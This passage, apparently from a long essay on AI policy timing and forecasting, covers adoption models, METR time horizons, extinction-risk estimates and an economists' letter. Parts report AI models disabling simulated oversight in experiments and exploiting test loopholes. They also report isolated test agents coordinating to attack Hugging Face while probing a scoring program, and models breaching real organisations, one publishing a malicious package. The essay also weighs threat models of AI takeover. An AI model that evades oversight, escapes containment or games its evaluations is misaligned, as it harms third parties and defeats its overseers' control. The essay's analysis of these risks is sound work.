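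The same calculation shows where to set the trigger for an if-then commitment. If legislators start writing a law only when a model reaches the trigger, they would have to set it at about one twenty-third of the dangerous level to finish in time, and a false alarm is quite likely at that level. If the law already exists and the regulator needs only two months to apply it, the capability grows by about 41% in that time, so the trigger can be set at about 70% of the dangerous level. Passing the law in advance therefore lets a government wait longer before imposing the burden.

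Technology tends to change faster than law, which scholars call the *pacing problem*. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, argue that governments should respond by making radical efforts to keep their options open. They assume that transformative AI (AI that would profoundly change society) is possible, and address readers who agree.

### Can the work on AI risk wait?

The economist Robin Hanson argues for waiting in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*. In his default scenario, AI develops like energy or transport, with many competing suppliers whose products improve gradually, and people mostly deal with problems as they appear. If an AI that schedules taxis stopped sending cars to passengers, the taxi firm would soon notice and replace it. An AI in charge of an army could do substantial damage before anyone cut off its supplies, but Hanson compares this to a coup by human officers, which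 societies already have ways to prevent. For AIs that might injure bystanders, such as those that drive cars, he thinks liability insurance would be enough.

He also thinks early research on controlling AI is poor value. Engineers have usually needed to know in detail how a system works before they could control it, and nobody knows in detail how future AI will work. Money invested now instead of spent will also pay for more research later. At a return of 5% a year, $1 million becomes about $1.6 million in ten years.

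Hanson's argument depends on whether AI progresses smoothly or in large jumps. He doubts that a few breakthroughs could lift one team's AI far above all the others, because innovation in such a broad field has rarely worked that way. If he is right, early failures will probably be small and will serve as warnings, so *s* will be high. If he is wrong, a disaster could happen before there is any clear warning.

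Hanson's observation that no machine learning system seemed remotely inclined to mount a coup now needs qualification. Since he wrote, models in laboratory experiments have disabled simulated oversight, though only after researchers told them to achieve a goal at all costs. Hanson could reply that these are the harmless early problems he expected.

The usual reply to him is that the last chance to prevent a harm comes before the harm itself. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts the development of AI, explains this in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*. He defines the *point of no return* as the day when people who are trying to reduce the risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly, and gives three examples of how this might happen before any AI held political power:

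- One group has contained an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people. Nobody knows how to make it safe, and other groups will soon build and release their own.
- Weaker AI systems have become so profitable that political opposition makes it impossible to slow their development or keep them out of positions of power.
- AI systems that are good only at persuasion have made public debate so tribal that governments no longer take the risk seriously.

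The second example damages Hanson's case most because it does not require a sudden jump. AI could improve as smoothly as he expects, and governments could still lose control of it in the way Collingridge described. Gradual progress makes a warning more likely, but people may still be unable to act on it.

A reader of Kokotajlo's essay objected that a point of no return exists only relative to a particular means of intervention. For example, the moment when it is too late to catch a falling ball depends on the strength of the net. Kokotajlo agreed, and said he had meant the point relative to a group of people and their influence. He also accepts that influence may fade over several years rather than vanish in a day. The objection makes the point of no return harder to date, but it also means a government can postpone it by preparing stronger measures.

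### Learning from time and learning from use

Economists have also built mathematical models of how quickly a society should adopt AI. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, an outcome they call a disaster. If a disaster comes, some sectors cannot switch back, and the damage is proportional to how advanced the technology has become.

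Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming. In one numerical example, there is initially a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, and if it is, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. By Bayes' rule, the probability falls to about 8% after 20 quiet years and about 3% after 40. It is therefore best to adopt the new technology first in the sectors where a disaster would do least damage, and add the others as confidence grows. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, compared with 2% for the old one.

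If the new technology grows by 3.8% a year, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Faster growth is a reason to adopt more slowly because a more advanced technology would do more damage in a disaster, and because a short delay takes away only a small part of the total benefit when growth is fast. This holds only if the damage in a disaster would exceed the technology's benefits. In sectors where the damage would be smaller, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

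Acemoglu and Lensman also find that private firms will adopt the technology too quickly if they bear only part of the damage. One remedy is to keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until a disaster has become sufficiently unlikely. They stress that the true values of their model's parameters are very uncertain, so the periods of 40 and 60 years are illustrations and not forecasts.

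Their case for delay relies on the assumption that society learns about the danger over time, however little it uses the technology. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) noted in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher had made the same assumption about land. Gans (2024) shows in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* what happens if people learn about harms only by using AI.

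Suppose full use of AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, but there is a 30% chance that AI is harmful, in which case it also does damage of 4 in each period. A gain in the second period is worth 90% as much as the same gain in the first. If people could not learn whether AI is harmful, they should not adopt it, because the expected result is 1 − (0.3 × 4), a loss of 0.2 per period. But suppose full use in the first period would reveal whether AI is harmful, and people could then stop using it. They would have a 70% chance of gaining 1 in the second period, which is worth 0.63 now. Subtracting the expected first-period loss of 0.2 leaves a gain of 0.43, so they should adopt AI at once.

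If they cannot stop, full adoption has a negative expected value in both periods. Gans compares the best level of adoption in the first period with what it would be if no learning were possible. In his comparison, an optimist is someone who would adopt AI even without learning anything more, and a pessimist is someone who would not:

| How people learn about harm | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
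|---|---|---|
| By using AI | Adopt faster | Optimists adopt more slowly; pessimists may adopt faster |
| In a laboratory, without using AI | No change | Optimists adopt more slowly; pessimists do not change |

The two models therefore differ mainly in their assumptions about where knowledge comes from, and which assumption is right probably depends on the harm. A laboratory test can show whether an AI model gives instructions for making a poison. Such tests are much less useful for predicting how education will change when millions of pupils use chatbots, because pupils and teachers will change their behaviour in response. Gans's argument is strong for harms of this second kind, provided that schools can still withdraw the chatbots.

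His argument is weak for catastrophes. In his model, people suffer the damage for one period, learn from it and stop, which they couldn't do if the disaster killed everyone. Limited experiments can sometimes avoid the problem. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose that a regulator first decide whether to allow immediate release or require a controlled trial, then use what it has learned to decide whether the system should be publicly available. This works only if the trial is safe and the system behaves during it as it would in ordinary use.

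### What delay costs

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom counts the people who would die while the world waited to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. About 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, and he thinks superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must decide whether to have a dangerous operation that could cure it.

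His simplest model assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence would either kill everyone immediately or extend their remaining life expectancy to 1,400 years. The second figure is what people could expect if their risk of death stayed at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If *x* is the probability that everyone dies, launching superintelligence increases life expectancy when

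(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any *x* below about 97%. The result depends enormously on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence would extend remaining life expectancy only to 60 years, the limit falls to about 33%.

Besides launching superintelligence now or never, Bostrom considers delaying the launch while researchers make it safer. In most of his calculations the best delay is short, typically less than ten years, unless the initial risk is very high and safety improves slowly. Waiting achieves little if safety research makes hardly any progress. A short wait is enough to make the system much safer if progress is very fast.

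Bostrom often finds it best to develop AGI quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before releasing it. He expects safety research to progress fastest during that pause, because researchers can study the system itself. To do so, they must be able to contain the system safely and have time before a competitor releases another one. In Kokotajlo's first example, researchers do not have that time. Bostrom also warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

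Bostrom's calculations also count only people who are already alive. Someone who includes all the future generations that extinction would prevent could reach the opposite conclusion, and Bostrom argued in 2003 that on this view even very long delays could be justified if they made extinction less likely. In a forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he cautions that deciding which timing is best overall would require considering other important factors. The best timing also differs among living people, since an old or seriously ill person has more to lose from delay than a healthy young one. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as mostly a case for rushing and calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

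In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) would accept a one-year delay that reduced the probability of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that reduced it by one point. At Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, or roughly 0.8% of the eight billion alive. If AI would prevent all these deaths as soon as it arrived, a one-year delay would save lives on balance only if it reduced the probability of extinction by more than about 0.8 percentage points. If AI would prevent only a tenth of them, the threshold would be about 0.08 points.

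Barnett doubts that delay would reduce the risk even slightly. He argues that aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because people used them widely and corrected the faults they found. Gans's model favours early adoption under the same assumption about learning. But those technologies failed one flight or one patient at a time, so people survived to make the corrections. The harm from delay also depends on the policy. A ten-year ban on advanced AI could postpone many medical discoveries, while a requirement to test a model for a month before release would postpone them by a month at most.

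## How reliable are forecasts about AI and its harms?

Researchers have measured how quickly AI systems improve, but they have few cases from which to learn how often a given ability leads to harm. That pace could also change. Bengio and colleagues think that by 2030 progress could plausibly slow or stop, continue as before, or accelerate dramatically because AI has begun to speed up AI research.

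A forecast that AI will cause a particular harm combines a prediction that systems will acquire some capability with a prediction that people will be harmed as a result. Suppose a forecaster thinks a capability has a 90% chance of arriving within five years, and a 2% chance of causing an epidemic if it does. The combined probability is 1.8%. Raising the first estimate to 100% would increase the combined probability only to 2%, while raising the second to 20% would increase it to 18%. A good capability forecast therefore cannot make up for a poor estimate of the harm that would follow. Human extinction is a much more extreme outcome than an epidemic, and the evidence for its probability is of a different kind.

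### How long a task can AI complete?

The best-known measure of AI progress comes from METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models. Its researchers estimate how long skilled people need for a set of mostly software tasks, then give the same tasks to models. A model's *50% time horizon* is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. METR fits a curve on which a model's odds of success (its chance of success divided by its chance of failure) fall as tasks get longer:

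odds = (*h* / *t*)^*β*

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, and *β* is how steeply success declines as tasks get longer. If *β* is 1, a model with a four-hour horizon has 4 to 1 odds of succeeding at a one-hour task, or an 80% chance, and a 20% chance of succeeding at a 16-hour task.

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, had a horizon of about three and a half minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had one of about five hours. METR (2026) estimated in January that horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023. Its older set of tasks had given an estimate of 165 days. Horizons that double every 131 days grow about 48-fold in two years, while those that double every 165 days grow about 21-fold, so changing the set of tasks can more than double a forecast.

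METR's figures for how long tasks take humans are a weak point, because it had measured these times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for errors in these times. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but the horizons themselves could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. If horizons double every four months, an error of that size shifts the date at which AI reaches a given horizon by only about five months. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR recruited more skilled people for the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

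The statistician Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that AI models have almost as much trouble with two-minute tasks as with 30-minute ones. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. So moving from three minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who draws one straight line through all the years treats the two increases as equally difficult.

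By the spring of 2026, the best models were too capable for the test to measure reliably. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it then had. In November, METR published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

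According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models do less well on tasks that require judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the results useful. Models are improving at designing tests, however. METR rates the newest ones "borderline above the bar" and rated those from a year earlier clearly below it.

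Ordinary work is harder for AI than the tasks in METR's benchmark. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses internal company data to estimate that the length of task AI completes 80% of the time is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolating METR's trend gives figures 33 and 41 times as high, respectively.

The data Naam uses for OpenAI also show fast improvement. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The odds of success roughly tripled for both. If *β* is 1, the time horizon also tripled, doubling about every four months, much as in METR's tests. This calculation is rough, and Naam finds far slower growth between June and October at the 80% level.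 Still, the calculation suggests that the benchmark overstates the length of tasks AI can do in practice more than it overstates the rate of improvement.

The relevant success rate depends on the harm. A company that wants to replace an employee needs AI to succeed nearly every time. A criminal who can try a hundred times may need only one success, so for him even the 50% horizon could be too strict a measure.

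### Forecasts of capability

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit, ran a tournament on long-term risks for subject experts and *superforecasters*, people with excellent records on earlier questions, often about politics. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) compares their forecasts with the outcomes known by then. On four AI benchmarks, the experts had given an average probability of 24.6% to the results that AI later achieved, and the superforecasters 9.7%. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The experts had put the chance of this happening by 2025 at 8.6%, and the superforecasters at 2.3%.

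More recently, people who work closely with AI have also underestimated its progress. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* describes a forecast for models that answer without first writing out their reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, it gave a median prediction that these models' time horizon would pass seven minutes by 2028. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra probably had a horizon of 15 to 40 minutes. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher found their own forecasts about software engineering much too conservative a month after making them. Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* predicted that the fast trend would probably slow that year or the next, which has not clearly happened yet.

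Other forecasts predicted faster progress than occurred. In April 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within about two years. The project later graded its predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted. In December 2024, the median prediction on the forecasting site Metaculus was that the first general AI system would arrive in 2031. By July 2026, the median had moved to October 2032, still about six years away.

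The AI Futures forecasters then revised their forecasts several times in one year. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median date for an *automated coder* had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. They define this as an AI so useful that a leading company would sooner dismiss its software engineers than stop using AI to write code. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved their dates slightly earlier again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, but acknowledged that nobody knows which time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

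The largest change followed METR's investigation of Anthropic, published on 5 November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models had been improving since October 2025 at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. That put events five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*, although the project's own grading had earlier found them behind schedule. Under even the project's most aggressive model in August, the chance of such a speed-up by November was below 4%. All the group's forecasters now think that an AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027,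 unless people deliberately slow development.

One report may be too little to justify such a large revision. METR said it would not be surprised if the total speed-up were anywhere from a factor of 1.3 to a factor of 3. If the true figure were 1.3 and AI accounted for 80% of the speed-up, as METR roughly guessed, AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of only about 1.2. That is within the range of 1.15 to 1.3 that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected for the year, according to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

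Outsiders also have trouble checking the finding. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause.

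These records support a forecast that AI will be considerably more capable in a year. They support any particular date for a milestone much less strongly, since forecasters have missed by years in one direction and then revised their forecasts by a year or more in the other. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of an AI fully automating AI research in 2027 at somewhat below 50%, and warns against any plan that works only if this happens or only if it doesn't.

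### From capability to harm

Before the 2024 elections, AI-generated video and cloned voices were already good enough to deceive people. In January 2024, experts surveyed by the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years. Researchers at Britain's Alan Turing Institute later identified only 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes in the British general election, and found no evidence that AI had changed the result. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 uses of AI in that year's elections around the world. They found no intent to deceive in half of them, and thought the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI.

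The forecasters correctly predicted that false videos would become easier to make, but they were mostly wrong about the effect on elections. Politicians already had plenty of false material to use, and voters still had to see it and believe it. The studies do not rule out all harm, because they covered only one round of elections and concentrated on material that spread widely, so they would have missed many private messages. Criminals did find cloned voices useful, since they could profit from deceiving one person at a time.

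Forecasts of biological harm have gone wrong at a different step. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters to estimate the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic, deliberate or accidental, that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. It fell back to 0.4% if governments also required companies that make DNA to screen their orders and AI developers put safeguards on their models. Over ten years, these annual risks add up to about 3%, 14% and 4%, respectively.

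Most of the experts expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. The institute then had existing models tested and found that OpenAI's o3 had apparently done so by April 2025. The experts' capability forecast was therefore off by at least five years. Their estimate of the resulting harm remained untested, but by their own figures the risk would already have been 1.5%.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus from genetic material. Some could use AI models and the internet, and the others only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it, so the trial found no significant difference on its main outcome.

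The trial recorded only nine successes, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. The group with AI did better on four of the five tasks, though no difference was statistically significant. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The result is good evidence that AI of mid-2025 did not turn beginners into competent virologists, despite its score on the written test. It gives much less reassurance about later models or about attackers who already have some training.

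It is too early to judge most forecasts of job losses from AI. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (2026), the economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen report that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI is 19% below that of their peers. In *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), Massenkoff and McCrory, two economists at Anthropic, found no systematic rise in unemployment among highly exposed workers and only suggestive evidence of weaker hiring among the young. The findings differ partly because the two papers measured different things. A firm that stops recruiting graduates can reduce their share of its jobs without dismissing anybody. Neither result settles Amodei's forecast, which extends to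 2030.

### Agents in real systems

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked. OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents on 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

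Anthropic disclosed at the end of the same month that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, some as early as April. Anadolu Agency reported that one of the models had published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 systems. These observed harms were small compared with the forecasts of catastrophe, but they led both companies to pause some of their work.

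Researchers had foreseen the type of behaviour seen in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) described systems that get high scores in ways their designers did not intend, or do damage outside the task. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues warned that models were increasingly exploiting loopholes in tests. They were chiefly worried that tests would miss dangerous capabilities, whereas in July the test itself led to the harm. Companies can use such warnings to decide what to guard against, but nobody can score them as forecasts because they give no date or probability.

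Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, two prominent critics of AI companies, dispute that the incidents confirm the warnings. They argue in *主張：「超知能」近づく？* (2026), an opinion piece for the Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review, that the real cause was poor security and that talk of "rogue" models shifts responsibility from a company to its product. They are right that the companies built and ran the systems and failed to contain them. But poor security explains how the agents could get out, not why hundreds of them attacked another company when their task did not require it. A forecast of loss of control has to include the chance that people will configure something badly, which these cases suggest is not small.

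### Can anyone estimate the probability of extinction?

Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament also estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They had months to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

| Group | Lower quarter of estimates ends at | Median | Upper quarter begins at |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
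| Superforecasters | Close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should not rely on any probability estimate for AI existential risk. They see three ways a forecaster could justify such an estimate to a sceptic, and think all three fail for this risk.

1. *Past cases.* An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, who form a *reference class*. Forecasters have compared AI with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but none of these reveals how likely people are to build superintelligence or lose control of it.
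2. *A tested theory.* No asteroid has wiped out humanity, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, know how frequency falls with size, and can estimate what size would cause a global catastrophe. Nobody has a comparable model of technological progress and government.
3. *A track record.* People might trust a forecaster who has often been right. But being right about elections is poor evidence of being right about an event unlike any election, and the usual scores hardly penalise someone who exaggerates very small risks.

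They support the last claim with a thought experiment about two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never reports less than 1%, even for an event with a one-in-a-million chance. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it takes about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another, to reliably detect the exaggeration.

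A few hundred questions about rare events could reveal that a forecaster overstates small risks. Suppose he gives a probability of 1% to each of 300 independent events whose true probability is one in ten thousand. By his estimate, about three of them should happen, but almost certainly none will. If his estimate were right, the chance of none happening would be only about 5% (0.99^300). The lack of a reference class is the more serious objection, because it would still be doubtful whether skill at predicting floods or bank failures extends to superintelligence.

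Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who fear AI are more likely to study its risks or forecast them. This is plausible, but forecasters in the tournament underestimated progress on AI benchmarks. Narayanan and Kapoor would trust superforecasters over AI experts if they had to choose, yet the superforecasters were less accurate on the benchmark questions. These errors do not show that either group underestimated the risk of extinction, but they weaken the case for preferring the lower estimates.

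Forecasters who defend such probabilities reply that people make claims about the future anyway, and that using numbers reveals disagreements that words can hide. One official may call a risk "negligible" at one in a hundred and another at one in a million. They also point out that a single event can be worth forecasting without a good reference class. For example, Metaculus users forecast whether Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023, which it did on 24 February 2022. They put the chance at 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% by late January and 70% by 11 February, while some commentators were still writing that no invasion would happen.

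The invasion shows that judgement can be informative when evidence, such as troops gathering at a border, arrives quickly. If a forecast of extinction came true, nobody would be left to score it, so defenders of such forecasts put more weight on events that would come first. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of an AI catastrophe in the next decade at 0.1%, and a worried colleague at 10%. They agree that any such catastrophe would follow an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down a national power grid, but the sceptic gives that attack a 1% chance and her colleague 80%. If the attack happens, Bayes' rule raises the sceptic's estimate to 0.1/1, or 10%, and her colleague's to 10/80, or 12.5%, so two estimates that were a hundredfold apart become nearly equal.

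This is the best argument for asking for numbers, and it works even if the original 0.1% and 10% were guesses. But it requires both people to accept the link between the attack and the catastrophe, which is often what they dispute. The defenders also hope that good short-term forecasters will turn out to favour one view of the long term, but there is little evidence of this so far. When the Forecasting Research Institute compared the tournament's participants, it found no clear relationship between their accuracy on the questions already due and the extinction risk they had predicted.

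Warnings are harder to check when they don't state a probability. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, said in November that AI systems could potentially take over within six to 12 months, according to *Quickly, There's No Time*. If a year passes without a takeover, he may have been wrong or the world may have been lucky. The result could count against him only if he had stated a probability.

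Narayanan and Kapoor support forecasts of milestones and economic effects, where people can build up a track record. But such forecasts can be correct without giving a minister useful information about jobs or safety. For example, Metaculus users gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040, though the question defined this as performance on examinations in mathematics, physics and computer science.

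Extinction estimates are therefore too unreliable to decide close cases. If a measure were worthwhile only when the risk exceeded 1%, the AI experts' median estimate would justify it but the superforecasters' would not, and nobody has a good way to choose between the two. The disagreement matters much less for a measure that would be worthwhile at a risk of 0.01%, because both medians would justify it.

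### Where the medical comparison fails

A doctor who says that a patient has a 10% risk of a disease means that about ten in a hundred similar patients developed it. Forecasts about frontier AI can't draw on a similar group of cases, because frontier AI has only one history, which is still in progress. METR's charts contain many models, but these are successive products of one industry whose companies learn from one another, so they are more like repeated scans of one patient than records of many. Frontier AI has also not yet reached the stage that people fear.

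The treatment threshold also requires an estimate of the risk *without* treatment. Astronomers can calculate what happens if nobody deflects an asteroid, and climate scientists can project emissions without new policies. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that AI has no such baseline, because developers already work on making systems controllable in order to sell them. A forecaster who gives a 5% chance of catastrophe may be assuming today's safeguards, much better ones, or none, and the figure can't be used in the doctor's formula until the forecaster says which.

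Forecasts about AI can change the outcomes they predict, because AI developers read them. A prediction that a rival will automate research next year may persuade a company to hurry, which makes the prediction more likely to come true. A warning can also turn out to be false because it led people to prevent the harm. Before the 2024 elections, technology companies promised to detect and label deceptive AI content. Little disruption from such content followed, but nobody knows how much of that was due to the companies.

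There is no untreated comparison group for a worldwide danger, so the historical record alone may never show who was right. Suppose governments adopt the safeguards against epidemics that the biosecurity experts considered, and ten years pass without an epidemic. The chance of that outcome is 96% if the safeguards hold the risk to 0.4% a year, but it would have been 86% even without them, at a risk of 1.5% a year.

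## Should policy rest only on harms already observed?

Because forecasts about AI are uneven, some people want governments to act only on harms that have already happened. Once people have documented a harm, a legislator knows who suffered it and which product caused it. She can write a narrow law and later check whether the harm has become rarer. She has no such check on a law against a harm that has not happened yet.

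### The economists' letter

A short letter made this a public dispute in July 2026. Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham organised it, and more than 200 economists and AI researchers signed it, including sixteen Nobel laureates, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). The signatories wrote that AI may become radically more powerful over the next ten years, and that this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster, with large job losses as well as big gains in living standards. They said economists, policymakers and technology leaders must therefore "act now" to understand these effects and build institutions that steer AI towards complementing people. Two days later nearly 2,000 people had signed, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026), which attributed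 the broad agreement to the letter's tight and vague text.

Korinek said that societies had decades to adapt to steam, electricity and computers but may have only a few years to adapt to AI, so "waiting for certainty means arriving too late".

Mani Basharzad of the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank in London, replied to the letter in FEE's *We Need to Do Nothing About AI* (2026). He would do nothing about AI until there is clear evidence of widespread economic harm, and he points out that every prediction in the letter depends on the word "could". A widely cited survey found that four in ten employers think entry-level roles could disappear within five years, but that is also an expectation rather than an observation. Basharzad cites the economist Valentin Boboc, who argues that entry-level jobs are growing fastest at firms that adopt AI aggressively. He blames Britain's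 high youth unemployment on payroll taxes, the minimum wage and sickness benefits.

Boboc's finding is weaker evidence than it looks, because a firm that uses AI to win customers may hire graduates while its rivals dismiss more of them. So jobs can grow at the firms that adopt AI and still shrink overall. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors had already found that young people's employment was falling behind in the jobs most exposed to AI, though other economists found a much smaller gap. Basharzad's rule therefore needs a standard, but he does not say how large a fall in employment would count as widespread harm, or how sure economists would have to be that AI had caused it.

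The economist John Cochrane, of Stanford's Hoover Institution, made a fuller case on a podcast from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. He hopes AI will be as important as the steam engine, and objects mainly to the idea that governments should steer it. He thinks anyone who wants to regulate should first document a market failure, then show that the rule would fix it, and then consider how the regulator might fail. He says the signatories did not even document a market failure.

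Cochrane gives several reasons to expect regulators to fail:

- *Protection of large firms.* AI companies have spent enormous sums on models that rivals may soon overtake, so they have a motive to support rules that keep rivals out. If a licence costs $10 million, a company with revenue of $10 billion spends 0.1% of it, while a start-up with revenue of $10 million spends all of it.
- *Censorship.* A government that must approve a chatbot before release can also ask it who won an election, and withhold approval if it dislikes the answer.
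- *Lost benefits.* Cochrane says vague fears held back nuclear power for a generation, which left people with expensive electricity and a worse climate problem. He says Europe lost the benefits of genetically modified food in the same way.

He would deal with problems when they appear, the way people did with aeroplanes. He accepts that some workers will lose out. When automated looms spread in Britain in the early 1800s, skilled weavers' wages fell, even as textile jobs multiplied and clothes became cheap.

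His example of nuclear power is weak, because its regulation became stricter partly in response to real accidents, such as the one at Three Mile Island in 1979, and not to forecasts alone. His example of genetically modified food is stronger. The European Union approved no new modified crops between 1998 and 2004, although nobody had shown that the approved ones had made people ill.

The suspicion about large firms also deserves attention, because Lichtenberg (2026) reports that the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic signed the letter and that Korinek was on leave at Anthropic when he helped organise it. But a motive to support regulation does not make the forecast false, and many signatories have no tie to these firms.

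Other critics mostly wanted to know what the signatories were asking for. The blogger Noah Smith declined to sign until he knew exactly what the actions would be. DeLong (2026), in *Why I Didn't Sign the "We Must Act Now" Statement (Yet)*, reposted Smith's essay and agreed that people who win support for a vague call for action often have a specific policy ready to propose next. mtslive, in *A Call For Action on AI Raises More Questions*, observed that opinion about which companies would dominate AI had changed several times in six weeks, so institutions designed for one of those moments might not suit the next.

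In *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter*, geekway rewrote the letter. The new version made the forecast slightly stronger, calling it "likely" that AI will become radically more powerful, but replaced the passage about steering with a call to build "the capabilities needed to respond quickly and effectively". It uses the forecast to justify preparing now and leaves any restriction until later. Most of Cochrane's objections do not apply to this approach, because a better system for retraining workers does not censor chatbots or keep start-ups out of the market. Preparation still costs money, though, and Cochrane doubts that governments would choose well. He says California's plans for workers displaced by AI, which include worker-owned firms and subsidised jobs, are old policies being given a new justification.

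### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor think extinction estimates are too unreliable to guide policy, and they offer a more developed alternative in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They predict that AI will change society as electricity and the internet did. Those changes were large but took decades, because organisations had to find uses for the technology and rearrange their work around it. They expect people to remain in control of AI throughout.

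They want governments to reduce their uncertainty and to make society *resilient*, meaning better able to withstand harm and recover from it, whatever its source. They divide the measures into four groups:

1. Protect institutions that AI might weaken, such as a free press.
2. Build the expertise in government that good defences and laws require.
3. Take steps that help whatever AI becomes, such as early-warning systems, reporting of incidents and protection for whistleblowers.
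4. Take steps that help if AI is a normal technology, such as encouraging competition and the open release of models.

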